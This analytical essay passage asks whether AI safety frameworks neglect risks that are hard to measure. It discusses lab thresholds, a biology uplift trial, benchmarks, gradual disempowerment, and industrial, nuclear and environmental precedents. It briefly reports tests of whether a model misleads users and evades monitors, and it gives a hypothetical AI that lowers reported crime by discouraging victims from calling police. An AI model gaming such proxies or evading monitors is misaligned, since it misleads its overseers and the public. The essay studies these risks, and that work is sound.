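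Measurability doesn't explain every choice. Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments, yet OpenAI removed it from the framework, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Hacking is among the easiest dangers to test, but Anthropic's 2025 policies set no formal threshold for it. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because much of the necessary information is classified, so outsiders can't fully study the risk even if governments can measure it.

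Anthropic has come to rely less on fixed thresholds. Its original policy set capability levels, each with required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes a safety roadmap and risk reports central and includes rules for outside review. A written report can discuss a danger that has no test, but outsiders would find it harder to prove that a company had broken its word. Porter described this weakness of expert judgment in government agencies.

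Thresholds can also prompt action before anyone is sure that a model has crossed one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had shown that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. The framework has no equivalent stopping point for a model that deceives its evaluators.

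OpenAI also tested Astra for problems outside its tracked categories, such as deception. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning and actions before it covers the tracked categories. The tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, misleads users and evades monitors. Page count is a crude measure of effort, but OpenAI clearly hasn't abandoned these problems. The larger difference is in the consequences of a bad result, because only the tracked categories have a level at which development must stop.

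### What a laboratory trial can settle

A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. The most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters off. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

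The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time, plus the cost of the laboratory and staff.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

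The range is wide partly because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. AI companies released newer models between the end of the trial in August 2025 and its publication in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

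Even if the result had been precise, OpenAI's advisers would have had to judge whether a 1.4-fold improvement counts as "meaningful," because the framework doesn't specify.

The trial was still worth running because cheaper tests had given a different impression. AI models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work, but they were much less help to novices who had to do the work themselves. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

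A company that releases a new model every few weeks can't run an eight-week trial for each one. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests, which it describes as proxies, and uses laboratory studies and outside experts as an occasional check. So even among measurable risks, this approach favors the ones that evaluators can measure quickly.

### Two models with the same score

Quick measurements can also miss large differences in how well models do ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI combines many *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test problems, into one index of AI ability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. But when Epoch gave the models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% (Kelly Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…*). None of the six models tested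 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives two reasons why benchmarks can mislead. They often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The second reason fits the two-task model, because a high benchmark score attracts customers and investors, while few people notice whether a model can pick out the most important finding in a set of data.

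The 17-point gap may be less reliable than it looks, because the project's October round used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With so few tasks, one model could gain an 18-point lead by getting perfect scores on two that the other failed completely. Hand-graded scores also depend on who grades them. But benchmarks have problems too. Epoch had just reviewed eight of them, and it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

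If two models with the same index score can differ this much at office work, two models with the same score on an automated hacking test might also differ in how much they would help a real attacker. An evaluator who saw only the scores would treat the models as equally dangerous.

### When AI does the optimizing

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will widen the gap between people's ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure, because machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error. Trial and error works when people can measure the results. For example, someone who wants to win votes for a candidate can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping voters decide whether the candidate would be good for them is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether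 the help succeeded.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system could compare thousands of policies and choose one that discourages victims from calling the police. Reported crime would then fall whether or not actual crime did. People have long dealt with bad proxies by noticing the damage and changing the rules. Christiano feared that AI would eventually become better at producing good figures than people are at noticing what the figures miss, and that people would slowly lose the ability to steer society.

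This argument is about what AI systems will do to the world rather than how safety researchers spend their time, but it relies on the same mechanism as the two-task model. The first assumption may even fit AI better, because training a system only to improve a number gives it no reason to do the unmeasured task, whereas a researcher usually cares about that task.

However, developers train their models on people's judgments of whether an answer is helpful or honest, as well as on simple numbers. These judgments can reward qualities that are hard to count, but only as far as people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. The disagreement is therefore about whether human judgment can keep up as AI systems improve. The biology trial and the Epoch tests both suggest that careful checking is slow.

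### A risk that every model could pass

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk for which testing models may not help at all. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do more and more work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose out to those that don't, and countries will face similar pressure. Workers who strike and citizens who protest will then have less power. Losing influence in one area can also reduce people's influence in another. For example, a government that taxes AI companies to support people without jobs might keep those people comfortable, but it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Eventually people could lose all real influence over their future, even if no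 AI system disobeyed an instruction.

Ordinary statistics could look excellent while this happened. Workers now receive about 60% of US economic output. Suppose output grows from 100 to 400 while the workers' share falls to 20%. Their total income rises from 60 to 80, so they can buy more than before, but their share has fallen by two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*.

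Evaluators can't test a single model for gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes as resulting from many AI systems, with no single defining event. Every model in the economy could pass every test at the three companies and still contribute to the problem. Much of the effort to prevent it would therefore have to come after a model's release, in how society uses AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

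Kulveit and colleagues propose some indicators, such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. But they say there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or government serves people. They also ask how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A minister who uses AI to draft laws might gain power over the civil service or merely approve what the AI writes, and the count of AI-drafted laws would be the same either way.

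The risk may also be less likely than it sounds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause political upheaval or leave companies with too few customers, and either could slow AI development. Without agreed indicators, it is hard to tell which side is right.

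Gradual disempowerment would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, however severe it was. But a test at an AI company might be the wrong way to measure it. Statistical agencies and legislatures can better observe who makes decisions in an economy, so the risk's absence from company frameworks doesn't prove that society neglects it.

### From speculation to policy

Supporters of testing reasonably reply that measurement has brought severe risks into policy. A few years ago, the idea that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon was mostly speculation. Researchers turned it into specific questions about what a model can do, and companies based protections on the answers. According to GovAI, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

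Researchers worried about engineered pandemics before they built tests for the risk, which also counts against a simple measurement bias. Google DeepMind has since gone further by using "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). In the two-task model, work like this moves a risk from the unmeasured task to the measured one, where a bonus can help.

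The reply is strongest for dangers that evaluators can find by examining one model, such as skill at hacking, and weaker for those that depend on how millions of people and AI systems interact. It also doesn't show what the researchers who built the tests would otherwise have done. Finding out would require knowing how many people at each company worked on each risk before and after the company adopted thresholds. Companies publish hundreds of pages of test results but rarely publish those staffing figures, so the frameworks are good evidence of which risks can stop a model's release but offer little evidence of crowding out.

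## Earlier cases from industry, nuclear weapons and environmental policy

Oil companies, environmental agencies and governments with nuclear weapons also had to divide their effort between harms they could count and risks they couldn't. Investigators and historians have reconstructed many of those decisions, sometimes using the kinds of internal emails, budgets and bonus plans that AI companies rarely publish.

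### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge measured only the bottom nine feet, and at one point it showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

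The refining industry distinguishes *personal safety*, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns explosions, fires and toxic leaks. Personal safety is easy to measure because companies can count the injuries that need more than first aid and adjust for hours worked. BP's version of this rate counted a fatal fall the same as a cut that needed stitches. In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive, in a year when three workers died there.

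Some process safety figures were getting worse. The first and third rows of the table come from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), and the second comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP set up the panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, after the explosion.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
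| Process-safety action items closed | 95% | Not given | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

BP's indicators of explosion risk were mixed, because losses of containment rose by 52% while overdue inspections fell by 15%. But since BP had such indicators, the risk of an explosion was easier to measure than the risk of losing control of AI.

Some direct evidence that injury rates displaced process safety comes from BP's Texas City refinery. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said executives considered intervening further there but held back because injury rates had improved. In 2003, the refinery also dropped the closure of process-safety action items from its bonus formula. The manager in charge of process safety said the closure rate had fallen since then, as the two-task model of incentives would predict.

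The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates and concentrated on sites where many workers got hurt. It made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations there. Few of its inspectors were trained for process-safety inspections, and an inspector can visit only so many sites a year, so attention was scarce in this case.

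Cost-cutting is a strong rival explanation. BP aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, when much of the equipment was in disrepair. Cost measures made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan and safety only 10%. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapor, but the company chose a cheaper option. Managers under this much pressure to cut costs might have put off repairs even if nobody had counted injuries. The Baker panel was more cautious than the Chemical Safety Board about the role of money. It said it lacked the information to determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety projects, though it found that process safety had not always received adequate resources.

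Managers had also been warned. The business plan for 2005 included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe.

The injury rate was harmful mainly because it reassured BP's executives, who treated it as a measure of safety in general, including safety from explosions. This differs from the crowding-out claim about AI, because people don't take a data center's water use as a sign of whether they can control the AI inside it. A closer parallel would be an AI company whose executives see that its model rarely helps with dangerous requests in tests, and take this as a sign that it would also accept being shut down.

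### The Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The disaster killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. Executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent injury record, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

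BP's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf showed that none of its own employees had been injured badly enough to miss work. The entries for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks had no numbers. There was no entry for *kicks*, in which oil, gas or water unexpectedly enters a well and can start a blowout. The Macondo well had a kick on March 8, 2010, six weeks before the disaster, and the crew was slow to respond. BP's rules required a report in the company-wide incident system, but nobody filed one. BP's team leader for the well later said he hadn't known about the requirement.

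After the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that injuries had been declining and that the accident was "a terrible exception to that trend." But injury rates mostly reflect how often people slip, fall or get hit by objects, so the decline was little evidence that a blowout had become less likely.

Companies could have tracked the larger danger of blowouts. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the oil spill, lists 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or more than five a year. Most did not become disasters, but they were frequent enough for the industry to study. The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both places. It took this as a sign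 that safety culture and regulation mattered, and called for an independent safety authority. But in years without a disaster, a death rate mostly reflects everyday accidents, so it might be no better a guide to blowouts than BP's injury rate was.

BP was under pressure to cut costs here too. Its head of drilling in the Gulf had specific targets for cutting costs in 2009 but none for process safety. So the second disaster is no better than the first for telling the two explanations apart.

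Investigators responded to both disasters partly by asking for better measures of safety. One of the Baker panel's ten recommendations was that BP develop *leading* indicators, such as overdue inspections, which can give a warning before an accident, and *lagging* indicators, such as leaks, which count past failures. It also asked BP to help the industry agree on a common set of indicators. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made a similar recommendation and urged BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

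Agreeing on indicators is difficult. At the end of 2005, BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections, and its refinery in Carson, California, reported about 360. Nobody could tell from these figures which refinery was further behind, because Toledo had counted every point at which workers measure a pipe's thickness, while Carson had counted whole piping systems, each with many such points.

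The industry did make some progress. Its trade association used to base safety awards only on injury and illness records, and in 2010 it gave one to a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven workers. The association later added process-safety data to its criteria.

### Fallout in milk and teeth

In the 1950s, the nuclear arms race caused a harm that scientists could measure. Tests in the atmosphere scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on grass that cows ate, and children who drank the cows' milk stored it in their bones and teeth. The US Public Health Service monitored milk, and in 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth, eventually about 300,000. Children born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in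 1950.

Laboratories could express these results in an agreed unit, radioactivity per gram of calcium. Their measurements covered only exposure, and scientists disagreed about how many people it would make ill. The larger danger was nuclear war, and nobody could measure how likely it was, even though governments could count warheads.

At first, the measured harm from fallout helped draw attention to the unmeasured risk of nuclear war. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, campaigned against both nuclear testing and the arms race. In November 1961, an estimated 50,000 women in about 60 American cities joined a one-day strike for peace, and some carried signs about contaminated milk. A parent who came to such a protest because of strontium would also hear about disarmament. Some AI safety advocates hope the campaign against data centers will recruit people in the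 same way.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, partly because they were hard to monitor. Governments could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but a small underground one could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. President Kennedy won support for the treaty by promising the military an extensive program of underground tests. The United States tested about twice as many weapons after the treaty as it had before.

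*From Activism to Apathy*, a 1984 article by the historian Paul Boyer, describes how public concern about nuclear war then faded. In 1959, 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem. By 1964 only 16% did, and soon it disappeared from the surveys. Meanwhile the weapons programs continued. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 in 1980. The total number of American warheads peaked in 1967 and declined, but the number on long-range missiles and bombers roughly doubled during the 1970s.

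Boyer gave five reasons for the loss of interest:

- The treaty and better relations with Moscow made the danger seem smaller than it was.
- Tests moved underground, so people no longer saw mushroom clouds on the news or read about strontium in their milk.
- Government and industry promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy.
- The theory of nuclear deterrence was both reassuring and too technical for most people to challenge.
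- The Vietnam War took up activists' time.

Only the second reason is closely related to measurement, and even there the clouds may have mattered as much as the milk readings. Vietnam is the clearest case of competition for attention, since many of the same people and organizations turned from the bomb to the war. But most of the drop in public concern recorded in polls had happened by 1964, before the first American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in March 1965. The war therefore better explains why activism stayed low than why public concern initially fell.

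The effects of the end of fallout and the easing of tension are harder to separate. The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in October 1962, and Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link the following June, so people had some reason to think war had become less likely. The polls also measured priority rather than worry, so fear of nuclear war may have fallen less than the poll figures did.

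Two later protests suggest that measurement was not essential to public opposition. In 1968 and 1969, residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle opposed plans to base nuclear-armed defensive missiles close to their homes, and President Nixon moved the program to remote missile fields. These residents were reacting to a nearby site, much as people do to data centers. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, although fallout from testing was no longer a major public issue. New missile deployments and talk in Washington of fighting a nuclear war had alarmed the protesters.

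Fallout therefore doesn't fit the crowding-out claim well. Attention to nuclear war was high while people could measure fallout in milk, and it fell when the treaty largely removed the fallout. The case suggests instead that campaigners who rely on a measured harm to attract support may lose that support once someone fixes the harm. A coalition that campaigns on a data center's use of drinking water but also worries about loss of control might likewise lose support if the data center stopped using that water.

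It is also hard to call the treaty a mistake, because ending atmospheric tests prevented further harm from fallout. A 1999 Institute of Medicine review cited an estimate that radioactive iodine from tests in Nevada would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States, with a range from about 11,000 to 212,000. Continued protest might have restrained the arms race. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits activists with real influence on governments, while others give more weight to leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Until that disagreement is settled, nobody can say how much harm the loss of public attention did.

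### What the Environmental Protection Agency worked on

In 1986, Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to compare environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, appeared in February 1987. It ranked 31 problems, from indoor radon to oil spills, separately for four kinds of damage: cancer, other illnesses, harm to ecosystems, and harm to things like buildings, crops and scenic views. The staff considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They did not consider the cost of reducing that risk or whether the agency had the legal power to act.

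Measurement affected the ranking. The group that studied cancer could estimate annual cases for many problems, but the group that studied other illnesses had no common unit, since there is no obvious way to add asthma to birth defects. The second group had to weigh how severe each illness was, how many people were exposed and how large their doses were. All four groups had poor data and relied heavily on judgment.

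The report compared the rankings with opinion polls and the EPA's programs. It concluded that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' view of the risks. Four problems illustrate the role of measurability.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA effort | How measurable it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High for cancer | Low | Low | Well, with a cheap home test |
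| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High | Poorly, since exposure is hard to trace |
| Polluted runoff from farms and streets | High for ecosystems | High for water pollution in general | Low | Poorly, since there is no pipe to meter |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems | Low | Low | Well for carbon dioxide, poorly for damage |

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In December 1984, an engineer named Stanley Watras set off radiation alarms at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was not yet producing power. The radiation came from his home, where radon was nearly 700 times the level at which the EPA would soon advise people to act. The agency estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year, based largely on the health records of miners. Few environmental risks were better supported by evidence, yet radon got little attention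 from the public or the EPA.

Hazardous waste sites, by contrast, got a great deal of money even though their harm was hard to measure. Investigators could analyze the soil, but they had trouble establishing how much of a chemical had reached people and whether it had made anyone sick. In 1978, families in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that chemicals were leaking into their neighborhood from an old dump called Love Canal, and the disaster focused attention on hazardous waste. Congress responded in 1980 with a $1.6 billion cleanup program, Superfund, and in 1986 gave it another $8.5 billion for five years. Love Canal had a company to blame and victims who had not chosen the risk, whereas radon comes from rock beneath people's own homes.

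Polluted runoff fits the crowding-out claim better. The Clean Water Act of 1972 required factories and sewage plants to get permits for the waste from their pipes, which inspectors could sample. Rain also washes fertilizer and oil into rivers from millions of fields and streets, and the law did much less about this runoff. Measurability probably contributed to this difference, because a permit has to set a numerical limit that someone can check. But farmers also had political influence, and a few thousand factories are easier to regulate than millions of landowners.

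Global warming seems to fit as well, but in 1987 it was also a distant problem, with no popular remedy and no law that required the agency to deal with it.

The comparison doesn't show that any of these problems drew effort away from another. Superfund got most of its money from special taxes, largely on oil and chemical companies, and Congress might not have raised the same money to fight radon. The mismatch between risk and effort may also be smaller than it looks. The staff ranked only the risk that remained after regulation, so waste sites could have ranked low because the EPA was spending so much on them.

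### A treaty on ozone

The EPA's experts also put the loss of the ozone layer among the highest risks, and the report listed it as a problem to which the agency devoted relatively little effort. Only seven months later, in September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. They agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in many refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century.

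Governments acted while the science was unsettled. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would break down ozone high in the atmosphere. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. If governments had responded only to the latest estimate, they would have had less reason to act after each new report.

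In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in earlier decades. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but its data-processing software had flagged the low readings as possible errors. Scientists did not yet know whether CFCs were to blame. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the Antarctic losses out of their case because nobody could yet explain them. The strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible came from research flights that were still under way when the treaty was signed.

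The treaty shows that governments can act on a risk before they can trace it to a cause or count its victims. But it is only a partial counterexample to the crowding-out claim, because ozone was much easier to measure than loss of control of AI. Scientists had an agreed unit for ozone and an Antarctic record that went back to 1957. The EPA forecast that unchecked CFC use would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. Governments could also count and limit tons of CFCs, much as they count computing operations in laws on frontier AI, but they had a better understanding of how the proxy related to the danger.

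The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thought the public had taken more interest in the ozone hole than in climate change for reasons that had little to do with numbers. In a 2000 article, *Knowledge, Ignorance and the Popular Culture*, he argued that the ozone problem fit images people already had from films and video games, in which deadly rays break through a protective shield. It also led to simple advice, such as wearing a hat and sunscreen. Climate change fit no such image, and people found it hard to connect with their own lives.

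Measurement can't easily explain the difference that interested Ungar, because the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa is about as old as the Antarctic ozone record. Imagery does seem to have mattered more in this pair of cases, but the most famous image was a product of measurement. The "hole" is a region of thin ozone that people know from color-coded maps of satellite readings.

Imagery also explains public interest better than it explains the treaty. Many American consumers turned against spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, years before anyone had seen a map of the ozone hole. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell substitutes. Replacing fossil fuels would have affected almost every industry. Ozone depletion and climate change differ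 in so many ways that one successful treaty can't show how much any single factor contributed.

For people who worry about loss of control of AI, the early response to aerosol spray cans may be more relevant than the later response to the ozone hole, because consumers and governments could take an easy first step while scientists were still arguing about the size of the danger.

### Displacement, neglect and hindsight

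The evidence of displacement is strongest for Texas City. Executives held back because of an injury rate, and inspectors who went to sites with many injuries had less time for refineries with other dangers. BP neglected process safety again on the Deepwater Horizon, but the evidence that injury rates caused the neglect is weaker. The public and activists neglected nuclear weapons after 1963. Fallout did not displace them, although Vietnam did on many activists' agendas. Radon lost out to a problem that was harder to measure, while runoff may have lost out to one that was easier to measure.

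These cases became well known because of how they ended, which makes them a poor sample. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) repeats a description of Texas City as one of several "iconic" incidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know. Engineers can learn from such an incident what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

The Chemical Safety Board's list of plants that had good injury records before a disaster has the same problem. Suppose 800 plants have good injury records and 200 have poor ones, and that over ten years 1% of the first group and 2% of the second have a disaster.

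| Injury record | Plants | Disasters | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Poor | 200 | 4 | 2% |

In this example, plants with good injury records were half as likely to have a disaster. But an investigator who studied only the 12 disasters would find that two-thirds of them had followed a good record, and might conclude that such a record was worthless or even a bad sign. The real numbers could be better or worse than these, but we can't work them out from a list of disasters. The board's argument is more convincing where it relies on how managers at a particular site used the figures.

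In hindsight, we also overlook the cases in which people neglected an uncertain risk and nothing happened, because nobody appoints a commission to investigate them. Officials have also done harm by taking an uncertain risk seriously. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an Army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped when doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralyzing illness. Vaccination may still have been a reasonable choice given the information available at the time.

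A fairer test would start with a list of risks that experts described at some past date, such as the 31 in *Unfinished Business*. Researchers could record how well people could measure each risk at the time, track the attention and money it received over the next 20 years, and only then look up how much harm it did.

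## When it is right to favor measured harms

Putting measured harms first is not always a mistake, though BP's executives were wrong to let an injury rate reassure them about explosions. There are good reasons to doubt Premise 4, the claim that effort spent on measured harms would do more good elsewhere.

Measured harms already have victims. If hiring software rejected a woman because of her race, she has already been harmed, and nobody needs to estimate the chance of it. A government that spends a billion dollars on preventing loss of control over AI, however, might be preventing something that was never going to happen.

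Officials can also check whether they are reducing a measured harm. A city that pays a data center to recycle its cooling water can read the meter a year later and stop paying if water use hasn't fallen. But a useless program to prevent loss of control over AI could look as successful for ten years as one that worked, because no loss of control would have occurred in either case.

Finally, people can refute claims about measured harms. Karen Hao's figure for the proposed data center in Chile was about 1,000 times too high, and others could find the mistake because there was a right answer. Nobody can check an estimate that humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct by 2100 in this way. Even if humanity survived, that would not show the estimate was wrong, since things with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

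### Guesses in the form of numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. The second is to work it out from a reliable theory. For example, scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit Earth, because they know from thousands of small impacts how the frequency falls as the size rises. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, which is the only one available for AI extinction because there are no similar past events and no such theory.

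These judgments vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

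Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records, which normally help people decide whom to trust, don't do so for very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%, even to a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that a flawless rival was better.

The problem is less hopeless than this suggests, because their two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. Suppose both instead answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five events would happen, but the flawed forecaster would expect ten, which would probably be enough to tell the two apart. The stronger objection is that skill at predicting dam failures and freak storms might not carry over to predicting extinction caused by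 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI could end the world are more likely to study the question. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but only a small one for overestimating a rare event, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that stops companies from releasing their models openly burdens particular people and owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one, though quantification fixation may lead people to give it more weight when it is stated as a percentage. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she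 put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

They still favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. We can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as we can know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing how likely a crash is. But they leave their argument against restrictions for a later essay, and anyone predicting how restrictions would affect the chance of an unprecedented disaster also has no past cases or theory to rely on.

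### How the prior settles the ranking

Even a very uncertain estimate contains some information. A standard formula from Bayesian statistics shows how much weight to give it:

best estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Suppose a foundation wants to know how many thousands of lives it would save by doubling the work on a problem.

- *m*, the prior mean, is what the foundation would expect from a typical problem before looking at this one.
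- *s*, the prior spread, is how much problems typically differ from that mean.
- *x* is a new estimate for this particular problem.
- *e* is the typical error of that estimate.

The result is a weighted average of *m* and *x*. An estimate with half the error gets four times the weight.

In this invented example, *m* is 1. For the vague risk with a prior spread of 1, the calculation is (1 + 0.3)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.3.

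| | New estimate (*x*) | Error (*e*) | Best estimate if *s* = 1 | Best estimate if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Vague risk | 30 | 10 | 1.3 | 15.5 |

A foundation should treat the estimate of 30 as mostly error and favor the measured harm if it thinks problems differ little from one another. If it thinks they differ a lot, it should take the estimate more seriously and favor the vague risk. The ranking reverses when *s* is about 2.7.

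The foundation has to choose *s* by deciding which earlier efforts are comparable, because measuring the harm more precisely doesn't determine it. The spread should be narrow if work on AI resembles road safety programs, most of which do a moderate amount of good, and wide if it resembles medical research, in which a few discoveries such as the smallpox vaccine account for much of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of similar past events therefore applies to both sides, since a person who dismisses the vague risk is relying on a narrow prior that nobody has measured either.

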